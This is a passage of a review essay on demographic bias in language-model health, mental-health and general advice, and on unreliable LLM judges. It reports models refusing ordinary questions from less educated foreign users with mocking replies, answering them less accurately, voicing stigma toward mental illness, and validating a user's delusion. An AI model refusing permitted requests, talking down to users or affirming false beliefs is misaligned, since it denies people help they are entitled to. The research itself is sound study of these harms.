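### Advice after a real conversation

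In all three studies, a language model rewrote the messages for tone, and its anxious versions may not match how anxious people write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead. They took 8,011 chats between 1,396 people and various language models from a public collection that records each person's ethnicity, sex and age. They placed each chat before 102 medical questions, such as whether someone who has had a headache for two days should see a doctor. Each question was worded the same for every user, and a physician had checked that the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

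The researchers tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Llama's answers differed significantly between Black and white users on just under half of the questions, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Both models tended to send non-white users to a doctor more often than white users, except for people of mixed ethnicity, whom they sent less often. They also answered men and women differently on many questions, but the paper describes no overall tendency to send either to a doctor more often. Qwen was less likely to recommend care to non-binary users, a very small group in the data.

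Older users were less likely than younger users with the same symptoms to be advised to see a doctor. This is the most worrying result, because many illnesses are more dangerous in old age.

The average differences were small. Those plotted for ethnicity and sex are roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would change a 50% chance of being sent to a doctor by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also chose the versions of the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

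The cause may be what users said rather than their writing style. Some may have stated their identity, and many of the chats were about personal values or controversial subjects, which can also reveal who someone is. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the models may have responded to signs of where they lived. The findings still matter for chatbots that keep earlier conversations, because a discussion of politics could influence a later answer about a headache.

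### Newer models

The newest models in these four studies date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5, on 1,387 cases. Each model questioned a simulated patient and then gave a diagnosis. The researchers varied the patient's education, command of English, occupation and emotional tone while keeping the medical record the same.

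Emotional tone had a modest effect on accuracy, and the effect differed between models. Education mattered more, with accuracy differing by about 7 to 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels. Models were also less accurate when the patient spoke like a manual worker. The task was to name a disease, not to decide how much care the patient needed, so the weak effect of tone does not show that newer models have overcome the problem.

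In a conversation, a patient's manner also affects which facts come up. In one example, a patient with heart failure talked vaguely about eating too much salt, and the model suggested a stomach problem. When another version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked about breathlessness and reached the right diagnosis. *MedDialBench* (2026) separates these effects by having simulated patients withhold facts, give false ones or express true ones badly.

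The models were generally less accurate when they had to question the patient than when they were given the full record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 24.7%, and Kimi-K2.5's from 72.0% to 41.9%. On 60 difficult cases, three junior doctors using the same simulated patient averaged 48%, compared with 27% for five models. Those five did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi-K2.5, which was the most accurate model in the main test, so the gap between doctors and the best models may be smaller.

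## Users with less schooling, weaker English or another language

In MedRoundsQA, a simulated patient's education affected the diagnosis more than emotional tone did. But less educated patients may have described their illness less clearly, so the result does not show whether a model answers the same question worse when the person asking seems to have little schooling. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by placing a short biography of an invented user before a multiple-choice question.

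### Biographies of invented users

One biography described Jimmy, a Texan who mends old cars and "didn't get much schoolin'". Another described Alexei, who comes from a Russian village, also mends old cars and writes halting English. Others described a neuroscientist from Boston and an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect. The researchers used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B every question both with and without a biography.

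Claude refused one group much more often than the others:

| Biography | Questions Claude 3 Opus refused |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Highly educated American | 3.3% |
| Less educated American | 3.0% |
| Highly educated foreigner | 3.8% |
| Less educated foreigner | 10.9% |

Little schooling and a foreign background together tripled the refusal rate, but neither raised it much by itself. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users under 2% of the time, no more often than they refused questions with no biography.

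Some refusals concerned ordinary health facts. Claude refused to tell a less educated user from a Russian village which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, and suggested a subject closer to his interests. It answered the same question correctly for the other users. The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.7% of those to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking in their wording, compared with under 1% of those to highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English.

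A few of the published examples of mockery still contain the right answer. When asked to name a type of diagram, Claude told Alexei, in mock-Russian English, that it was a bar graph. The researchers counted any reply that chose none of the options as a refusal, so some of those refusals (10.9% of replies) may have answered the question in the wrong form.

Accuracy also fell. In one comparison, the biographies differed in schooling and country but kept the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for the highly educated Iranian and 69.3% for the less educated one, compared with 94.1% for the highly educated American and 91.7% for the less educated one. Refusals count as failures in these scores, so they are not separate evidence. GPT-4 showed no significant drop in this comparison.

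Llama 3's results show why a question with no biography is a poor baseline. The model answered 88.7% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 74.3% when the biography described a less educated American, and 67.4% when it described a highly educated American. Any biography seems to have disrupted this small model, so the drop to 74.3% is not by itself evidence of bias against less educated users.

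Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may caricature people and so exaggerate the effect. Few users introduce themselves this way, but a chatbot's stored notes about them could include similar details.

### Raters' preferences as a possible cause

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the human ratings used in post-training contribute to the problem. A rater who knows little about a subject may prefer an answer that confirms a mistaken belief. A model trained on such ratings could learn to repeat the mistake to people who seem to know little. They suggest that refusals arise because training rewards a model for declining when an answer might mislead the user. They also think that prejudice in the training text against non-native speakers contributes.

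This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If raters rewarded the same misconception regardless of who asked, everyone would get worse answers. Answer quality would differ between users only if raters' mistakes were more common on messages that showed signs of little schooling, which could happen if, for example, raters wrote the messages themselves. The explanation also fits TruthfulQA better than SciQ, because few people have firm misconceptions about which animals share the amniotic egg.

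The study did not examine raters or training, but others could. Researchers with access to a model from before and after post-training could test both versions with the biographies. A gap only in the later version would suggest that post-training caused it, but would not show whether raters were responsible. To isolate the raters' effect, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, with experts rating the answers for one copy and laypeople rating them for the other. A simpler check would be to test a reward model. If it scored the correct answer above the incorrect one by a smaller margin after Alexei's biography than after the neuroscientist's, that would support the conjecture.

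### Newer models and plainer questions

The closest thing to a repeat on current models found little effect from schooling or first language. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, put 100 everyday questions about matters such as health, money and law to five models and varied what each had stored about an invented user. Notes that the user spoke English as a second language or had left school at 15 barely changed how often the answers left out something critical. A preference for simple answers changed it a great deal:

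| Model | Answers missing a critical point, no such preference | Stored note that the user prefers short, simple answers | "Please keep it simple" in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |

People who find medical language hard have good reason to ask for simple answers, so they may receive fewer warnings even if a model doesn't take their schooling into account. A short answer can still include the warning. When asked where to put a petrol generator during a power cut, Gemini answered in 23 words that it should stand at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. Language models wrote the questions and graded the answers, and no medical or legal expert checked them.

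Plain wording has a smaller effect when the user doesn't ask for brevity. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 60 low-risk health questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine, and worded them as people with high or low health literacy might. (Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information.) GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. An LLM judge found that all five models left out slightly more when answering the low-literacy wording, by 0.12 points overall on a five-point scale. But the high-literacy questions also gave clearer context, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of model mattered more, with Llama's answers scoring 0.79 points worse than DeepSeek's.

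Xu and colleagues also gave the models 300 posts by real people seeking medical help on Reddit and the Chinese network Xiaohongshu. Models that left out more in the main test tended to leave out more here too. This supports the ranking of the models, but it doesn't show that real people with low health literacy get worse answers than others.

*Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap in accuracy on medical exam questions that GPT-5.5 had rewritten in the style of users with different levels of education. GPT-5.4-mini answered 82.4% of the low-literacy versions correctly, compared with 83.4% when the original question came with expert instructions on how to reason. This was the only statistically significant difference between versions, and it was between low literacy and skill at prompting, not between less and more schooling.

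The exam result is compatible with the findings on omissions, because a model can pick the right option and still leave useful details out of a written answer. *DischargeSim* (2025), a test with simulated patients leaving hospital, is harder to reconcile with those findings. It reports that models communicated better with high-literacy patients, but that their answers were about equally complete and factually accurate across literacy levels.

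The best recent evidence on weak English is based on messages from general users, not patients. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks, such as emails and summaries, into English at different levels of fluency. They then tested 34 open models on the translated prompts. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points.

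Part of this difference comes from vague prompts rather than unfair treatment. Content was one of the aspects scored, and a prompt with a low content score is vague by definition, so the model has less to work with. Among prompts with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers, so grammatical mistakes do not seem to be the main problem. An LLM judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

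### Health answers in other languages

Researchers usually compare languages by translating an English question with a known answer, asking it in each language and checking every reply against that answer. When the replies are free text, a person or an LLM judge decides whether each one agrees with the known answer, omits parts of it or contradicts it.

An early example is XLingEval, which Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Better to Ask in English*. They translated 2,070 health questions into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 answered each one, then compared its own answer with an expert-approved one. The totals for the three collections of questions were:

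| Language | GPT-3.5's answer was more complete and appropriate | GPT-3.5's answer contradicted the reference |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 80% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 77% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 54% | 5.4% |

Medical experts who checked a sample mostly agreed with these labels, but the researchers could find only one expert for Hindi. Some of the questions came from consumers who had written to an American health information service, so their wording was closer to real use than that of exam questions.

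The strongest models have since closed most of the gap. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 questions in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts corrected every translation. On questions with fixed answers, five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. They averaged 79% to 84% accuracy in those three languages, while no open or specialised medical model exceeded 60%.

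Across all 14 models, scores averaged 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. They were 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 lower in Zulu. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) also found marked gaps for Swahili, Zulu, Wolof and Yoruba in nearly all of 56 models. Models have much less digital text to learn from in these four languages.

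Free answers followed the same pattern. Across ten models, an LLM judge gave low safety scores to 17% of answers in Swahili and 23% in Zulu, and found faulty medical terms in at least half of them. GPT-5.4 scored as well in the three languages with less text as in the rest. It refused none of the Swahili or Zulu questions, while the older GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the Swahili questions and 2% of the Zulu ones.

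Translation errors can distort such comparisons. In *HealMed*, correcting the machine-translated questions changed accuracy in Zulu by an average of 5.8 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. That is as large as any of the commercial models' gaps, so a test that relies on machine translation could create or hide a difference of that size.

Models do not always give their best answers in English. In *MIRA*, four of the five models left out less in Chinese than in English, while Llama left out more. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), language had an overall effect on the diagnoses of every model except OpenAI's o3.

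The models that people can run may be much weaker than the best ones. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, tested five small models that work without an internet connection, which matters in parts of northern Nigeria. A fluent speaker wrote Hausa versions of 12 English questions on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether he can stop treatment, which normally lasts six months. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines on a scale from 2 (correct) to 0 (wrong or unintelligible), with −1 for harmful answers.

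The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Some produced gibberish or replied in Swahili, and the two with medical training did no better than the others. A much stronger model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa and gave no harmful answers. The language alone therefore cannot explain the failures, though this conclusion rests on one strong model, and some of its answers are missing because of service errors.

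The small models' rate of harmful answers in Hausa is uncertain. The first rater judged 38% of their Hausa answers harmful, compared with 5% of their English answers. The second rater often disagreed, mostly over whether a garbled reply to an emergency is harmful. After the researchers decided to count such replies as harmful, the Hausa figure was 25%. The sample is too small to compare individual diseases or models with confidence.

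### When the right answer depends on the place

Checking every language against one reference answer assumes that the right advice is the same everywhere. It often is, as with how a drug works in the body, but guidelines, prices and available treatments differ between countries. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fracture risk from osteoporosis, which American doctors estimate with a tool that uses about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses more than 50. The language of a question also doesn't reliably show which country it comes from, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid or Buenos Aires.

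Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language technology researchers were divided.

A model that receives no information about a user's culture still has default values. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, measured them with ten questions from surveys of representative samples in 107 countries and territories. One question asks whether more respect for authority would be good or bad. An established method turns the answers into a position on a map with two axes, one from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. The researchers asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o,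 the same questions and calculated the distance on the map between each model and each country:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries when the prompt named no country. The distance between GPT-4o's answers and a country's own was 0.20 for Finland and 4.10 for Jordan. The researchers then used "cultural prompting", telling each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, and its average distance from all countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Cultural prompting brought the answers closer for 71% of countries and territories with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo.

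For some countries, the instruction made the match worse. The distance between GPT-4o's answers and Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43, perhaps because the model exaggerated what is typically Finnish. A national average is also a poor guide to one person's views, so a Jordanian who disagrees with the majority could get a worse match. Tao and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. They did not test medical advice, and the models they tested are now old.

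Cultural details can change a model's answer to a medical question when they should not. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) added such details to 150 exam questions, and a clinician confirmed that the correct answers stayed the same. One version described the patient as a Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city, another had the symptoms begin during evening prayer at a mosque, and a third included both details. Other versions described Southeast Asian and Indigenous Canadian patients. As a control, they added a neutral sentence about the patient's arrival at the clinic.

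Compared with the control, either detail alone barely changed the accuracy of GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-R1. Both together lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 90.7% to 86.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 94.0% to 86.9%. GPT-5.2's drop amounts to about six questions in 150, and it was smaller when the model had to explain its answer. The combined version changed the question in two places, while the control changed it in only one, so distraction may account for some of the loss.

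The opposite mistake is to penalise advice because it suits local conditions. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) evaluated Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives women in an underserved community in Mumbai information on sexual and reproductive health. They used questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which a model grades answers against criteria written by physicians. Myna Bolo answered 244 of the 330 questions and scored poorly. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it recommended rohu and katla, which are common in India, but the criteria called for fish sold in the United States. It also lost credit for saying that Indian government hospitals fit contraceptive coils free of charge, because the criteria called for information on American insurance and prices in dollars.

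Cultural differences did not explain every low score. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and was crying every day asked Myna Bolo for medicine, perhaps herbal. It suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to the doctor. Dey and colleagues attribute the low score for this reply to criteria that named drugs unavailable in India without a prescription. Their objection is fair, but depression after childbirth needs prompt treatment in Mumbai as it does elsewhere.

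Tuning Myna Bolo to score well on this test could make it less useful to the women it serves. It is not known whether its local answers lead them to better decisions, because the questions came from HealthBench and no patients took part. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether consistent or adapted answers lead to better outcomes for users.

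## Mental health support: unequal empathy and stigma

In mental health support, tone is part of the treatment, because someone who feels dismissed may say less, hide thoughts of suicide or stop asking for help. Tone matters less when a chatbot tells someone with a swollen wrist to get an X-ray, which is good advice even if it sounds brusque. A chatbot offering mental health support can give two people the same advice and still give one of them a worse reply. Suppose both write that they can't get out of bed and no longer answer their friends. The chatbot advises both to see a therapist, but it tells only one of them that this sounds exhausting and asks how long it has lasted.

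*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten documents that guide American and British therapists. Nine stress the relationship between therapist and client, eight stress emotional intelligence or empathy, and seven warn against stigmatising clients. By these standards, if a chatbot is colder to one group, that group gets poorer care.

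A high empathy score does not guarantee good care, because warmth can also be misplaced. Seven of the documents tell therapists to challenge a client's thinking where appropriate. But Moore and colleagues wrote to Noni, a chatbot on the support platform 7 Cups, posing as a user who believed he was dead, and it sympathised with his difficult feelings "after passing away".

### Race and empathy in replies to real posts

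Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Relate*, collected 12,513 posts from 26 Reddit forums, most of them about mental health, along with the replies other users had written. They then had GPT-4 reply to some of the posts. Two clinical psychologists read 50 posts, each with either a human reply or one from GPT-4, and rated three parts of empathy from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong):

- emotional reaction, such as warmth or concern
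- interpretation, which shows an understanding of the writer's feelings
- exploration, which asks about those feelings

The two psychologists scored GPT-4 at 0.86 and 1.11 for emotional reaction, and the human replies at 0.23 and 0.50. One psychologist also rated GPT-4 48% higher for encouraging the writer to change, and the other rated it about 35% higher. The scores for interpretation were similar. One psychologist found GPT-4 too direct, and the researchers suggest that a model with no experience of its own may seem to talk down to people.

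Comparing racial groups required many more ratings, so Gabriel and colleagues trained small language models to score the same three parts of empathy. Few writers had stated their race, so the researchers used GPT-4 to infer it from cues such as a mention of knotless braids. A researcher checked the inferences for 100 posts and agreed with 94% of them. The comparison covered 253 writers whom GPT-4 classified as Black, 58 as Asian, 47 as white, and 520 whose race it could not infer.

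GPT-4's replies scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy for Black writers and 5% to 17% lower for Asian writers than for white writers or those of unknown race, depending on the prompt. According to the paper's abstract, Black writers received less empathy than any other group, which is hard to reconcile with the larger gaps for Asian writers. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or age.

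Human replies were also unequal, with average empathy scores of 0.503 for white writers, 0.447 for Black writers and 0.439 for Asian writers. Black writers therefore received about 11% less empathy than white writers, and Asian writers about 12% to 13% less. When GPT-4 was told only to reply in the style of a mental health forum, the gap for Asian writers widened to 17%. But GPT-4 was generally warmer than the human volunteers, so an Asian writer could still have received a warmer reply from it than from another Reddit user.

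These were different people writing about different problems, so the gaps do not show that race caused the colder replies. In a counterfactual test in the same study, the researchers took 11 posts that gave no hint of the writer's identity and added either an explicit cue, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman", or an implicit one, such as a remark about wearing natural hair. GPT-4 and paid volunteers then replied to each version. GPT-4's scores, averaged over the four versions for each race, were 0.50 for Black writers and 0.51 for white writers. The volunteers' scores were 0.41 and 0.46, respectively.

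GPT-4's gap almost disappeared when the rest of the post stayed the same. One explanation is that the real posts differed in subject or setting. The collection included three forums for Black users, and Black writers received 17 human replies on average while white writers received fewer than six, which suggests that the two groups often posted in different communities. Or GPT-4 may react to many small signs of identity that one added phrase does not reproduce. Eleven posts are too few to choose between these explanations or to rule out a small effect of race.

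Gabriel and colleagues also tried two instructions meant to reduce the gap. Significant differences remained when they told GPT-4 not to use the writer's race, gender or age. Of the five prompts tested, only the instruction to use these attributes produced no significant racial difference. This result is promising but weak, because a comparison with 47 white writers can easily miss a real gap. The same instruction also had mixed results with GPT-3.5 and Mental-LLaMA, a model trained on mental health text, and all three models are now old.

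### Stigma towards people with a mental illness

Models can also be biased against people because they have a mental illness. To test for this, Moore and colleagues adapted a long-running American survey of public attitudes. They gave five models 72 vignettes of people with signs of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or with only everyday worries. Each model answered 14 questions about each person, such as whether it would be willing to work closely with them and how likely they were to be violent. The researchers counted unwillingness or an expectation of violence as stigma.

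| Model | Stigmatising answers overall | About people with alcohol dependence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75% | 79% |

Four of the five models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, and none showed any towards everyday worries. Every model always refused to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. The models gave these answers after a long instruction, based on the therapy guidelines, that told them not to stigmatise.

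Larger models were not clearly better. The largest Llama 3.1 model showed more stigma than the middle-sized one and less than the smallest. GPT-4o did not do significantly better than the older Llama 2, but that comparison is doubtful because Llama 2 often failed to answer multiple-choice questions sensibly.

A chatbot has no neighbours or family, so it is unclear what its answers to survey questions about them predict. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers differ from behaviour, and they also tested replies to ten messages that suggested serious symptoms. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time. Five therapy chatbots already available to the public responded appropriately only about half the time. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did worst with delusions, at about 45%. This may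 mean that people with delusions get worse support than people with other symptoms, but the evidence is weak because the test used only two messages per symptom.

Some newer models give less stigmatising answers. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the survey with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and added four conditions, among them eating disorders and bipolar disorder. The more capable Claude models chose fewer stigmatising answers, and asking models to reason first also reduced the number. But the written reasoning contained much more stigma than the answers did, and the more capable Claude models showed no less stigma in their reasoning. For instance, one model accepted a person with depression into the family because depression is treatable, which implies that a lasting illness would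 be a reason to refuse.

Instructing models to act as a therapist, as many support apps do, generally helped them choose a non-stigmatising answer but made their reasoning more insensitive. They were also more likely to treat ordinary worries as symptoms of illness. The person's race and gender did not affect the results.

It is debatable how much hidden reasoning matters to users. Sankar and colleagues argue that it would surface in open conversation, but they did not test conversations. Their main count includes remarks with only low stigma. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, also did the counting, after a check against 100 hand-labelled examples. It found the least stigma in its own reasoning about everyday worries, with 18 tags compared with 40 to 58 for other models. A judge from another company would make that result more convincing. The researchers work for BetterHelp, which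 sells therapy with human therapists and so has a commercial interest in the comparison.

### Generic advice and unfounded assumptions

Scores for warmth or stigma do not measure what users want from a chatbot. For *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Many LGBTQ+ participants valued a private place to talk without judgement. One turned to a chatbot after friends called being gay abnormal, and it told him nothing was wrong with him. Ten LGBTQ+ participants, but no straight participants, used chatbots to practise social situations. One woman rehearsed coming out to her brother with a chatbot playing his part. Her real brother reacted just as kindly, but she said relying on the rehearsal had been risky.

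The same people often found the advice too general. One man's colleagues had stopped inviting him to lunch because he was gay, and a chatbot told him to quit his job and improve himself. Another participant noticed that chatbots kept telling him he was a great person, while people on Reddit might suggest suing a manager who discriminated. Ma and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 LGBTQ+ participants were dissatisfied with the lack of personal advice, compared with 5 of the 13 others. The interviewers had asked only the LGBTQ+ group about needs related to identity, which probably drew more complaints from that group. The participants were also regular users from chatbot forums, so the study left out people who had tried a chatbot and given up.

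More recent tests have found that chatbots also make too much of a user's identity. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the public ChatGPT app (version 5.3) in March 2026. They asked 50 real questions from a counselling website in their original form, with a statement that the writer was straight, and with a statement that the writer was, for example, lesbian or transgender. They ran each version three times, which gave 450 replies. Stating an LGBTQIA+ identity made little difference to how complete or supportive the replies were. But ChatGPT mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity much more often than a straight one, and more often linked it to problems the writer had not described.

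The wording may explain part of the difference. In one example, the straight version began "I identify as straight" and the other began "I am a lesbian". The coders could also see which identity each reply was about.

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design. The researchers added a sentence of the same form, such as "I'm gay", "I'm straight" or "I'm Muslim", to the start of 1,307 real posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness. None of the original posts mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status. Some control versions described the writer as a student or a teacher, and one added nothing. The six models tested included Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent Google model, and several small or older ones.

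For posts about suicidal thoughts, the writer's stated identity made little difference to whether the models recognised the risk or gave a crisis line. (ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, by contrast, had disappeared when a message included normal laboratory results.) Identity had more effect on how the models explained the distress. Several more often attributed it to identity-related hardship when the writer's identity was marginalised. For example, a gay man who is miserable about his workload might receive a kind reply about how painful it is to live with prejudice.

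Discrimination harms mental health, so raising it is sometimes helpful. The mistake is to assume that a pattern across a group explains one person's distress. The man excluded at lunch had said that his sexuality was the problem and got advice that ignored his situation, while the writers in Goel and colleagues' test had not said that their identity was the problem. A chatbot could avoid both errors by asking whether identity has anything to do with the problem. The instruction that seemed to help GPT-4 may also have a drawback, since a model told to use a writer's race may respond more warmly but make more assumptions. Gabriel and colleagues measured only empathy, so their results can't rule this out.

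### When the result depends on the judge

Most of these comparisons use software to score the replies. Goel and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5-nano to judge how models handled identity. *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. In that study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote what a physician might say to a patient newly diagnosed with obesity, heart disease, pancreatic cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The 156 prompts varied the patient's age, sex, education and region of origin. Both models then scored all the responses from 1 to 3 for affective empathy (sharing the patient's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding them).

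Cognitive empathy was high for nearly everyone. Affective empathy varied by diagnosis, with Alzheimer's patients generally receiving the warmest speeches and heart patients often the coolest. Some of that may be appropriate, since Alzheimer's has no cure. There was no significant difference between men and women. The effect of education depended partly on the judge:

| Writer of the speech | Judge | Average affective empathy | Extra empathy for patients with at most a high school diploma, compared with those with a medical degree |
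|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | 2.34 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o | 2.35 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 | 2.08 | 0.46 |

A study that used only GPT-4o as judge would report that GPT-4o speaks more warmly to less educated patients, but the same speeches show no clear difference when Claude is the judge. Age could also explain part of the effect, because 12 of the 60 prompts for the least educated group concern children aged 8 or 12, and none of the patients with degrees are children.

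Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overrates its own empathy and Claude underrates its own. A simpler reading of the average scores is that both models rated GPT-4o's speeches as more empathetic, by 0.33 and 0.26 points. GPT-4o did score its own speeches significantly higher than four human raters from the research team did, but it also scored Claude's speeches higher than Claude did, so it may just give higher scores in general.

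Human raters found GPT-4o's speeches to African women less warm than those to European women (p = 0.029). Both model judges' scores differed in the same direction (p = 0.138 and 0.075). The researchers say that the models failed to detect the difference, but with so few speeches per group, one result just under the 5% threshold and another just over it do not show that people noticed something the models missed.

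Two language models judging the same answers can reach opposite conclusions about bias. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025), Liu, Qiu and colleagues had three small models answer questions from simulated mental health patients, and three small models judge whether each answer recommended self-care, a visit to a clinician or another medical resource. On one set of answers, Olmo's judgments indicated that patients who wrote with little detail were advised to see a clinician more often than those who wrote with care. Qwen's judgments indicated the reverse, and both results were statistically significant. Neither the patient's gender nor race made a significant difference to these recommendations.

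In a hypothetical example, two judges review 100 replies to patients who write briefly and 100 to patients who write in detail. Judge A counts any mention of a doctor, even a conditional one, as a recommendation to seek care. Judge B ignores conditional advice but counts a suggestion to talk to a therapist.

| What the reply advises | Brief writers | Detailed writers | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
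| See a doctor this week | 40 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| See a doctor if it gets worse | 30 | 10 | Yes | No |
| A therapist could help | 10 | 30 | No | Yes |
| Rest and keep a routine | 20 | 20 | No | No |
| **Total according to judge A** | **70** | **50** | | |
| **Total according to judge B** | **50** | **70** | | |

Judge A's ratings show that people who write briefly are sent for care more often, and judge B's show the opposite. If there were no real difference, a gap of 20 points would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so both results are statistically significant. Collecting more replies would make each result look more certain without resolving the disagreement. The judges agree on 120 of the 200 replies, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.17. In Liu and colleagues' data, kappa averaged 0.118, partly because one judge answered yes for nearly every answer about self-care or a visit.

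Judges can differ even more about empathy, since one may reward an expression of sorrow and another a good question. A judge's errors can also vary with the illness. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overestimated stigma most in texts about schizophrenia, by about 23 percentage points, though this estimate comes from only 78 texts. A judge with that tendency could make a chatbot look more prejudiced against people with schizophrenia than it is.

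Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. This would expose disagreements like the one in the example, but not an error that all the judges share. Human ratings have limitations too. The two psychologists in Gabriel and colleagues' study agreed only fairly to moderately on empathy (kappa 0.25 to 0.42). In a 2026 review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, 14 of 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated methods.

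The people who wrote the Reddit posts and counselling questions never rated the replies. Gabriel and colleagues write that a better test would be to follow patients over time and measure whether their mental health improves.

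## Tutors for school pupils

Unlike a chatbot that advises patients, which should usually give the answer, a tutor should often give a hint or a question pitched at what the pupil already understands, because the pupil may learn more that way. Tutors therefore have to adapt to each pupil, which makes bias hard to tell apart from good teaching. Most studies of tutors use counterfactual tests, which change only a label such as "low-income".

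### Choosing and writing explanations

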